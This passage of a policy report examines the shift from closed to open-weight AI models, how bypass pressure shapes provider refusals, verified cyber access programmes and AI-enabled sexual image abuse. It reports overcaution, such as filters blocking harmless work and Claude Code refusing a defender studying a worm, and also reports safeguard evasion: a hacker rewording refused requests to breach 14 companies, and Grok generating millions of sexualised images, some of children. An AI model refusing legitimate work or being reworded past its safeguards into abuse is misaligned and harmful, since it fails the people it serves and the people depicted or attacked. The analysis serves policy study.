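Use of closed models can also grow while their share falls. Spending on Vercel's gateway grew 27% in June, and over 96% of June's spending went to closed models, so customers spent at least 22% more on them than in May. The same thing happened on OpenRouter over a longer period. OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens in a week in November 2025, according to 刘 (2026), *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, and 210 trillion in the week to 22 November 2026, according to the English version of the article, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In early December 2026, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, processing 17.3 trillion tokens a week between them, more than twice what all models on OpenRouter had processed a year before.

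Some closed providers did lose share. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that Google's share of tokens for personal-assistant software fell by more than half in July 2026, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. DeepSeek had processed under 1% of all tokens on Vercel's gateway in April, but by July only Anthropic processed more.

Tokens are also a poor guide to the number of people or companies using a model. A programming request often contains more than 20,000 tokens of existing code, so one busy coding agent can use more tokens than thousands of short conversations. According to Business Standard's (2026) report on research by Mozilla, open models led on OpenRouter in tokens but not in requests. In June, when open-weight models had 29% of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran any such model in production, according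 to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Much of the shift may therefore come from a few customers who process a lot of text.

### American companies and Chinese models

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their spread in the United States has worried Congress. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of the House committees on China and on homeland security, published a report on it. According to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that startups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

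The inquiry had begun in April with letters to Airbnb and Cursor's maker. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its letter to Airbnb, quoted chief executive Brian Chesky as saying that the company used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was "fast and cheap". The committees objected that Chinese models censor their answers to comply with Chinese law, and that using them could endanger customers' data. But in their July letter to DoorDash, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairs acknowledged that such models could offer competitive capabilities at lower cost.

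The November report warns that removing Chinese open-weight models later would take years. It recommends barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. If Congress followed both recommendations, closed providers might win back little of the work they have lost, because companies could switch to American open-weight models.

The chairs chose their examples because those companies used Chinese models, so the examples don't show how common the practice is. They do give an idea of what kind of work moves to open models. Customer service involves many similar questions, and a company may not need the most capable model to answer them. It can use Qwen for that and still buy a closed model for harder work. Many companies on the gateways seem to split their work this way. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume customers'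 workloads used more than 30 different models on average, and that users of open models showed no loyalty to particular developers.

### What people use open-weight models for

In 2025, the most common use of open-weight models on OpenRouter was role-play, in which the model plays a character in a story, game or conversation. *State of AI* put it at about 52% of their tokens, with programming second at 15–20%. OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. It gave the researchers only the totals, not the prompts.

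Some of this role-play is sexual. Across all models on OpenRouter, including closed ones, the classifier labelled 15.4% of role-play tokens as adult content and nearly 60% as role-playing games. If the 15.4% also holds for role-play on open-weight models, adult content made up about 8% of their tokens (0.52 × 0.154). The true share could well be higher, because the classifier read only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and could miss a game that turned sexual later, and because people who wanted to keep their requests private had good reason to turn down the discount.

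*State of AI* attributes the popularity of open models for role-play partly to their looser content filters. Closed models' share of role-play tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late in the year, as would be expected if users were leaving to avoid refusals. But role-play also uses a lot of text, much of it for entertainment, so its users may be leaving because of price. Programmers process even more text, yet closed models still handled most of their work in 2025. This could be because filters rarely block programmers' requests, or because programmers gain more from a better model than role-players do. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

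The mix has probably changed since then. Even in 2025, programming and technology together made up 39% of the tokens that Chinese open-weight models processed, more than role-play's 33%. By November 2026, software accounted for 40.2% of all spending on OpenRouter and creative tasks for 6.3%, according to 刘. These newer figures include closed models, and they measure spending instead of tokens, which understates cheap activities such as role-play.

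### Why price alone does not decide

In the summer of 2025, customers on OpenRouter mostly used closed models, although they could have saved a lot of money by switching to open ones. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, combined daily data on prices and use from May to September with models' benchmark scores. Open models cost about 84% less than closed ones, weighted by use, and scored about 90% as high on a test of PhD-level science questions. Closed models still accounted for around 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue.

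Nagle and Yue then compared open and closed models with similar prices and scores. Customers used the open models 63% to 88% less, depending on which benchmarks the comparison included. It covers between 82 and 264 models in a single month. Some versions were not statistically significant, though customers used the open models less in all of them. Closed models may also have had other advantages that benchmarks don't measure, so the comparison cannot show that openness itself put customers off.

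In one case, customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's open model Qwen 3 235B, even though Qwen scored 75% on the science test, compared with 67% for GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2. Nagle and Yue calculated that average prices would have fallen by about 70% if customers had replaced every closed model for which a better and cheaper open one existed. They estimated that customers across the whole market could have saved $24.8 billion a year, but this figure is very rough because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of that market. They also note that customers could have saved some of this money by moving to newer closed models instead.

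Several of the possible reasons Nagle and Yue list for staying have little to do with the model's quality. A company may have spent months adjusting its software and instructions to one model's habits. It can hold an established provider responsible if things go wrong, which may not be possible with a small host. Managers may choose a famous supplier because nobody will blame them for it. Others are mistaken about the alternatives. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed a Chinese model could pass their data to China even if it ran on their own computers. The data do not show which of these reasons matters most.

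Better models are another reason to stay with hosted services, especially for long or difficult tasks. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open and closed models can both do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but closed models are ahead on tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Carey reports in *Mozilla Report* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on a demanding test of command-line work, while the best open model scored 67.9%. Carey adds that companies struggle to get open models into everyday production. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of the closed models' improvements. If so, some of the customers who seemed to be overpaying in 2025 were paying for improvements that the benchmarks missed.

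Customers tend to keep using the first model that solves their problem. *State of AI* grouped users by the month they started using a model. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. Even so, most had stopped, on a service where switching models takes very little effort.

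Open models were already much cheaper in 2025, so price alone cannot explain why their share grew so quickly in 2026. Better open models probably account for part of the growth. The spread of agents may too, because agents use so many tokens that a price difference too small to notice in a chat adds up to a large bill.

### Third-party hosts and local running

All the gateway figures count requests to hosted models. A customer who switches from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter stops paying OpenAI but still uses a hosted model. In 2025, Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts offering DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Each of those 16 hosts could still screen requests and close accounts. The growth of open-weight models on the gateways is therefore much stronger evidence of competition between hosted services than of people escaping all supervision.

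Nobody has comparable figures for models run locally. *State of AI* found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on OpenRouter, but warned that these are the models people most often run themselves. Their total use could have grown while their share of hosted traffic fell. The data also exclude companies that run larger models on their own servers and people who use a provider's own app or buy access directly from the provider.

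Download counts do not show how much people use open-weight models. A company that downloads a model once can serve it to a million customers, while an automated system may download the same files every time it starts. Many people try a model briefly and never open it again. The counts also leave out copies that users pass on to one another, and they do not record what anyone asked the model to do. Hugging Face (2026) uses many measures to describe activity on its site, but none covers what happens after a user has the file.

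### What fits the two economic models

These figures fit the adapted version of Ali and colleagues' formal model better than the original, which does not fit them because its middleman keeps all its customers or loses them all. In the adapted version, the weights are free and a provider needs a better model to charge much more than the running cost. Prices on OpenRouter followed this pattern in 2025, when most open models cost less than $1 per million tokens and some closed ones cost more than $10. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 still accounted for 22% of customers' spending on writing code, more than twice the share of the top Chinese model by spending, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

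The leakage model fits the overall pattern more closely because it allows for partial losses. Closed providers look like the marketplace that charges a high fee and tolerates some leakage, since their share of tokens is shrinking but they receive most of the money. That doesn't prove they planned it. It also may not last, as open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel more than tripled between June and August.

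The model also predicts that customers leave first where leaving is easiest. Gateways make it easier than almost anywhere else, because a developer can often change models by editing one line of code. Tencent's Hy4 flash, released on 16 November 2026, was among OpenRouter's five most used models in early December even after losing 65% of its volume in a week. A hospital with a long contract, or someone who has used the ChatGPT app for years, will not switch as quickly. The gateway figures therefore probably overstate how much work is leaving closed providers across the whole market.

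The most important prediction for misuse is that people whose requests a provider refuses are the most likely to leave. The growth of role-play on open-weight models is consistent with this, but the usage data contain no other evidence of this kind, and price could also explain the growth. The data would also miss a fraudster who ran only the refused requests on a model at home, because they would still count among OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users.

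## How the threat of bypass changes what providers refuse

A provider that fears losing users can keep them by refusing less. This weakens protection before anyone leaves, even against abusers who would never have turned to an open-weight model. The pressure comes mostly from lawful customers. A provider loses little when a fraudster cancels a subscription, but a security team whose work the filter keeps interrupting may pay a large bill and can now switch to an open-weight model.

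### The choice of strictness

Strictness is the share of requests a provider refuses or restricts. In this example, which uses invented amounts, s is the share of harmful requests that the filter refuses. The provider has 10,000 lawful customers who each pay $20 a month. A filter that stops only blatant abuse rarely bothers them, but one that catches nearly all abuse also blocks a lot of harmless work, so the revenue lost rises with the square of s. Harmful requests that get through cost the provider money too, in lawsuits and bad publicity. Its total monthly cost is

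k·s² + D(1 − s)

where k measures how readily customers leave and D is what it would cost to refuse nothing. The total is lowest at s = D/(2k).

If D is $80,000 and k is $50,000, the provider does best to refuse 80% of harmful requests, and it loses 1,600 customers and $32,000 in revenue. Then a good open-weight model comes out and makes customers twice as ready to leave, so k rises to $100,000. The provider now does best to refuse 40% of harmful requests, and it loses only 800 customers. Fewer customers leave, although leaving has become easier, because the provider lets through three times as many harmful requests. A low rate of departures is therefore poor evidence that protection against misuse is intact.

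If incidents had also become twice as costly, the provider would have stayed at 80%. Whether strictness falls depends on which pressure grows faster.

Even a provider that ignored revenue would not always prevent more harm by refusing more, because it cannot monitor the abusers it drives away. Suppose the share of fraudsters who leave equals the strictness, so half of them leave when the filter refuses half of their requests. Among those who stay, monitoring stops 30% of the fraud that gets past the filter. If those who leave can do as much harm elsewhere, the share of all fraud that the provider prevents is

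(1 − s)(s + 0.3(1 − s))

If their alternative lets them do only half as much harm, the provider also prevents 0.5s.

| Strictness | Fraud prevented, equally good alternative | Fraud prevented, alternative half as useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 35.6% | 48.1% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| 75% | 20.6% | 58.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

In this example, the best strictness is about 29% when the alternative is equally good and about 64% when it is weaker. This assumes that fraudsters who leave move all their fraud to the alternative and that nobody else monitors it.

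### What formal models add

Safety measures can also drive away a provider's customers by making its model worse at permitted work. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) analyses how this helps new competitors. It considers an established company and a newcomer that each divide their training data between performance and safety, two goals that partly conflict. Each company must keep its safety violations below a limit to avoid damage to its reputation, and the established company's limit is stricter because the public and regulators watch it more closely. The newcomer can enter the market once its model performs at least as well as the established company's.

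Even if the established company has unlimited data, a newcomer with no safety limit can match it with a finite amount. The safety limit leaves the established company with a loss of performance, G, that more data cannot remove. The newcomer's error keeps shrinking as its dataset grows, and it catches up when the size of that dataset is roughly proportional to

G^(−1/ν)

Here ν (nu) measures how fast error falls with more data. If ν is 0.34, an estimate for language models, halving G means the newcomer needs about 7.7 times as much data. An established company could make entry much harder by relaxing its own safety limit. The formula implies this incentive, but Jagadeesan and colleagues treat the limits as fixed and do not study whether companies act on it. Their mathematics also describes linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model. And the newcomer has an advantage only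 when the established company has a lot of data; otherwise, the newcomer needs about as much data as its competitor has.

Putting a filter around a model can reduce performance even if the model itself is unchanged. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. Customers can easily mistake this effect for a weaker model. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, many users thought it had become less intelligent, until outside testers found that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

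A legal minimum could stop providers from competing to refuse less, but a weak one can backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer who builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist who adapts it. Each can pay to make the product safer, at a cost that rises with the square of its contribution. Customers pay more for a safer product, the two companies share the revenue, and the developer moves first.

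Suppose, using their formulas, that revenue equals the final level of safety and the companies split it equally. With no regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. A regulator then sets a minimum of 0.38 for the specialist only. Although the product is already safer than that, the developer can now spend nothing on safety and leave all the required work to the specialist. The developer's profit rises to 0.19, and final safety falls to 0.38.

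If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, final safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies prefer this outcome, but without the rule neither could trust the other to do its share.

The two companies in this model are partners rather than competitors, and neither can evade the rule. The result applies most directly to rules that cover only hosts or app makers, which might lead developers to do less themselves. A minimum standard for all hosted providers would also reduce the pressure on each to refuse less than the others. It would not cover downloaded models, and if it made hosted models stricter, some users would have another reason to switch to downloaded ones.

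### Loosening for identified users

A provider can loosen its refusals for everyone, which also helps abusers, or only for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The second option can allow a stricter filter for everyone else. In the earlier example, if verified access kept professionals from leaving and so brought k back down to $50,000, the provider could return to refusing 80% of harmful requests from other users.

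OpenAI applied this approach to hacking in April 2026 with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models do to checking who uses them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to a request for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered a scanner to find vulnerable versions instead. The same model wrote the attack for a verified defender but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group, built a tool for attacking live websites and used it to break into a local test server. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking.

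Anthropic expanded a similar programme in October 2026. The company's generally available models "block most cyber work" but still help with tasks such as reviewing code and fixing known flaws, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Approved users get fewer blocks and access to Mythos. The table is based on the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
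|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applies with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that carries out test attacks must provide evidence such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. The US government takes part in reviews for the Specialized tier. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Anthropic also requires approved users, except some organisations, to let it retain their data so that it can look for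 misuse.

A verified account would be valuable to resellers of stolen access, which is a good reason for the programme's security rules. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow API keys.

### What drove the changes

Anthropic has also loosened a filter for everyone. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic said the filter had blocked too much harmless work. That doesn't rule out competition as a motive, because customers who are thinking of leaving often complain about mistaken refusals first. Anthropic could have made the same announcement because it had built a better filter, was responding to complaints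 or wanted to keep customers.

The 85% doesn't measure how much protection changed either. If 900 of every 1,000 blocked requests had been harmless, a better filter could have allowed 850 of those without allowing any harmful ones. If only 500 had been harmless, at least 350 harmful requests would now get through.

Anthropic tightened its cyber refusals for ordinary users in 2026, although open-weight models were only four to seven months behind in hacking by the middle of that year. In April it released Opus 4.7 with classifiers that check each request for dangerous cyber content. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a defender who was investigating a worm that targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. Claude Code refused to discuss the worm and pointed to the verification programme. Anthropic tightened the filters further with Fable 5 in June, and again after the US government's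 order. Fear of bypass should have led providers to loosen these refusals early, so the changes are a rough test of whether competition drives policy. Competition did not decide the direction of Anthropic's filters, though it may have kept them looser than they would otherwise have been.

Anthropic does take alternatives into account in one cybersecurity rule. In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says it aims to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. It considers vulnerabilities that those models can find low-risk, though its safety margin still blocks many requests to find them. As open-weight models improve, more requests count as low-risk without any change to the rule. Anthropic's stated reason is that when attackers can already find a flaw with another model, refusing to look for it mostly hurts the people who would fix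 it. It does not cite keeping customers as a reason. Other refusals don't depend on what other models can do. For example, Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all help with ransomware.

Competition should have mattered most for sexual content, since role-play was the largest use of open-weight models on OpenRouter in 2025. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, with age checks. In March 2026 the company postponed the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that some investors saw "relatively small upside" and a risk to OpenAI's reputation as it courted business customers. OpenAI's system for predicting ages was wrong about 10% of the time, and models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios. The company faced at least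 eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan still had no launch date in September.

The Next Web notes that smaller companies under less scrutiny already serve the market for AI erotica. This supports Jagadeesan and colleagues' assumption that established companies face stricter limits than newcomers. It also shows why competition may not lead a large provider to refuse less. The customers the provider could win back may be worth less than the business customers and investors it could lose.

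OpenAI has since tightened its rules for teenagers. In August 2026 it began automatically enrolling users it detected as under 18 in a stricter version of ChatGPT (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). This version avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Errors in age detection are easier to tolerate here than they would have been in the adult mode, because an adult mistaken for a teenager gets a more restricted chatbot, whereas a child mistaken for an adult could have received pornography.

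Business customers don't always want stricter models. Many of the loudest critics of cyber restrictions work in corporate security. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the US government to reverse its June order, which covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that any fix for the reported jailbreak would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Before lifting the order, the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported.

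### The case that restrictions burden defenders

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks strict hosted models make everyone less safe. Saxe (2026) points out in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that the same model can help an attacker find a flaw and a defender fix it. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Attackers can turn to open-weight models and train them further for hacking. Saxe expects them to avoid relying heavily on closed models, where the provider's staff may catch them. If so, restrictions on closed models mostly take a tool away from defenders. He would make strong cyber capabilities widely available on hosted models and rely on monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

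Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, though he accepts that this would help some attackers. He considers it more dangerous for much of the democratic world to run Chinese models that can execute commands on its servers.

Some attackers do rely on closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who was not very skilled but used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and got what he wanted.

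Uren thinks this hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer, and he agrees with Saxe that stronger guardrails would achieve little. But the case is also a problem for Saxe's proposal, which depends on providers catching abuse, because they missed it here. Saxe wrote in July 2026 that AI had not yet caused the crisis that supporters of restrictions feared. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, though it said the methods were not new.

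Uren argues that the abuse was missed because lawful testing and criminal hacking look the same unless one knows who is asking and why. Verified access gives the provider some of that information and answers much of Saxe's objection. A defender who passes the check can use more capable models than any an attacker can download, while the filter still applies to an anonymous user who merely claims to have permission. Anthropic has opened its lowest tier to independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software, so verified access isn't only for large companies.

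Some defenders will still be left out. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting organisations, including the legal environment they work in and whether they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic does not yet let security companies use this access in products whose customers can instruct the model directly. Because of high demand, reviews for the Red Team tier are also taking longer than the two-week target.

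Approval takes time even when it goes smoothly. A company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night may not be able to wait two days for approval, and it may not want a provider to keep logs that contain stolen passwords. Unless it has applied in advance and accepts the provider's data rules, it has the same reasons as Hugging Face to use an open-weight model.

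## Sexual image abuse: a case where local production came early

People have been able to run capable image models on their own computers since 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as a free download. Hosted image services mostly blocked sexual images of real people and of children, so anyone who wanted such images had an early reason to look elsewhere. This makes sexual image abuse the longest-running case of users bypassing hosted providers' restrictions. As far as anyone can tell, most of the people involved went to new middlemen who ran a model for them and refused very little, rather than learning to run one themselves.

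### How the supply formed

People made fake sexual images before these models existed, using Photoshop and, from 2017, face-swap programs, which put one person's face on another's body. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) explains that face-swapping took a lot of technical skill, so a small number of producers made the material, mainly of famous women. According to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), the creators of the most popular program also built MrDeepfakes, then the largest website for such videos, to encourage people to use their code. DeepNude, an app from 2019, automated the work. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) notes that the app could not produce images of men because its training pictures showed only women.

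Stable Diffusion gave these producers a general-purpose model that they could extend with small add-on files called LoRAs. Each file adapts the model to a particular style or person's appearance. Whoever makes one can share it for many others to download and use.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), found 34,439 models on Civitai, a hub for image models, that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" between November 2022 and December 2024. Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times, and 80% were LoRAs. The study also checked 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight family, on Civitai and Hugging Face. It identified 2,083 that reproduced a real person, and 96% of those depicted women.

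The larger number is a count of models rather than images, and not all of the models were for sexual use. Only 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and 0.1% "nsfw", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid such tags. Download counts also do not show how much people used the models.

A large share of the "Celebrity" models came from a few accounts. Of the 2,804 accounts that uploaded one, half uploaded only one, while a single account uploaded 975. Deleting the files does not reliably end the supply. Cui and colleagues studied sexual models that users of a 4chan board shared through an archive site. The original hub had deleted 63% of them at least once, but the archive still offered them.

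The capability lag gives little protection here, because an old model is good enough. In early 2026, the Stable Diffusion family still accounted for 42.4% of the fully synthetic images that Cui and colleagues found on the board, and Wan, an open-weight video model, accounted for 66.5% of the videos. These attributions came from an automated detector, which could not distinguish models run on somebody's own computer from models run on a website.

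### Nudify services and other new middlemen

People who use free models still have to install software, find files and correct the results. A nudify service does this work for its customers, who upload a photograph to a website, an app or a chat bot and get back a fake nude. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, 2023 was the year when a single photograph and an internet connection became enough to target any woman.

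*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 of these websites in July 2024, without uploading any pictures. Nineteen specialised in images of women. On the cheapest paid plans, an image cost $0.31 on average. Half of the sites told users they needed the consent of the person in the photograph, but none verified it. Many said they had built their service on open-source models. Five sold API access, so other sites could offer the same service under their own names.

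A nudify service could screen requests like any other host, but it makes its money from requests that other companies refuse. The operator pays nothing for training and sells convenience, which fits the adapted version of Ali and colleagues' formal model. At 31 cents an image, few customers have any reason to learn to make the images themselves.

The most recent count of these services is the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). It found 181 websites, with a combined average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. In 2023, the research company Graphika counted 34 providers with 24 million visitors in one month. The two counts aren't directly comparable because the newer one includes face-swap and general image-editing sites that lacked safeguards, so some visitors may have come for lawful reasons. Neither count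 measures how many visitors made an image.

The market is also less fragmented than one might expect from 181 websites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 sites closely and found at least 12 groups of domains, each apparently run by a single operator. Running several sites lets an operator reach different audiences and stay in business if one domain goes down. The sites depend on ordinary companies too, including app stores, hosting services and payment firms, some of which have acted against them.

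Freelancers sell similar help. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for sexual AI services on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, and 74.9% of the sellers had joined in 2025. Some offered to train a custom sexual model. Over half of the sellers aimed their services at people who publish on OnlyFans, a subscription site for adult content, so some customers may want images of themselves or of invented people. Even so, 82.8% of the listings offered features that could produce deepfakes.

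Other middlemen work without pay. Cui and colleagues collected 41 days of posts from the 4chan board where users post a photograph and ask somebody else to make a sexual image from it. They identified 16,876 requests and 24,105 sexual images and videos. Sixty-one accounts that each posted at least five items under a consistent name produced about a fifth of the material. Some used this free work to advertise paid commissions elsewhere. Requests rose when the most active producer opened a new thread, which suggests that a willing middleman creates some of the demand.

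Using face recognition, the researchers could match only 22.6% of the requests to a reply. The true share is probably higher, but many people apparently got nothing. The models were free, yet these users waited for a stranger to run one. In terms of the leaving rule, switching to a local model took too much effort for them, while posting a request or visiting a nudify site took almost none.

This evidence undercounts people who can run a model at home, because they have no need to ask on a message board and do not appear in the traffic of nudify sites. The 14.9 million downloads from Civitai suggest there are many of them. Most paid requests on Civitai were for LoRAs rather than finished images, according to research from Stanford and Indiana universities described in Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*. Customers who ask for a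 LoRA presumably intend to make the images themselves. Most people who obtain such images probably still go through a middleman, but nobody knows whether most of the images are made that way, because a few hundred skilled users could produce as many as a very large number of occasional customers.

### What the figures on victims include

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, has tracked AI-generated material since early 2023. Its figures give very different impressions depending on what it counts.

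| What the foundation counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that contained realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | Not available |
| Realistic AI images and videos | About 7,040 | 8,029 | Not available |
| AI still images only | Not available | 4,512 | 6,310 |

The 2025 total of 8,029 was 14% higher than the year before, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). But the number of reports rose by 154% in the same year, according to the foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Both can be true because a report can cover one image or many. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026, which exclude videos and are 40% higher than the total for all of 2025, or 2.8 times that year's half-year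 average.

The material has also become more extreme. Jacques (2026) reported in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* that 65% of the 3,443 AI videos from 2025 fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

All these numbers describe what the charity's analysts found or received, and they would rise if the analysts searched more. They are not counts of children, because one child may appear in many images. They also do not separate images from open-weight models from those from hosted services, so they cannot show how much of the increase is due to bypass.

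Children had sent 420 reports in 2026 to Report Removal, a British service for under-18s, about sexual images they believed somebody had faked or altered, already more than the 397 it received in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). These reports probably cover a small part of the cases, because a child has to find out about the image, know about the service and be willing to use it.

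Surveys of young people give much higher figures. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. A whole school of 1,000 pupils can hear about a single image, so the American figure is better evidence of how widely the problem has spread than of how many people it has harmed.

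Ordinary people now make up a large share of the adult victims. On the 4chan board, 55.8% of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Cui and colleagues call this a significant shift, but part of the difference comes from studying a different site. MrDeepfakes, which supplied much of the earlier evidence, allowed only celebrities as targets. The requests on the 4chan board are more informative, because users could choose anyone. Three-quarters of the requests named or showed someone who was not famous.

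### Grok, a host that supplied the abuse

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on its own servers and has built it into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women and children and telling Grok to undress them, put them in bikinis or change their poses. Grok posted the results publicly. It shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* says this took nine days.

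The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, made a broader estimate that included men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that 23,000 of these showed children. The sample is large enough to make the overall share fairly precise, but the figure for children is based on only about 100 sampled images. An AI system helped to sort the sample, and "sexualised" includes images without nudity.

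Users could get these images from a hosted provider. xAI controlled the server, so it could have screened every request, and the abuse was visible to anyone on X. Yet for about two weeks the company largely failed to act as a gatekeeper.

On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image editing to paying users, though The Star reported that others could still edit images. Five days later the company added safeguards against undressing people. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for posts that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and the start of April 2026. Most were posted in the two weeks up to 11 January. Users still posted about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, although by then Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

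The episode is also some of the best evidence that refusals by hosted services had been preventing abuse. Free models and nudify sites had been available for years, yet Grok produced about 270,000 sexualised images a day, while the 4chan board received about 590 explicit ones a day a few weeks later. Many of Grok's users probably had not been getting such images elsewhere, because they were willing to type one line under a photograph but not to visit a nudify site.

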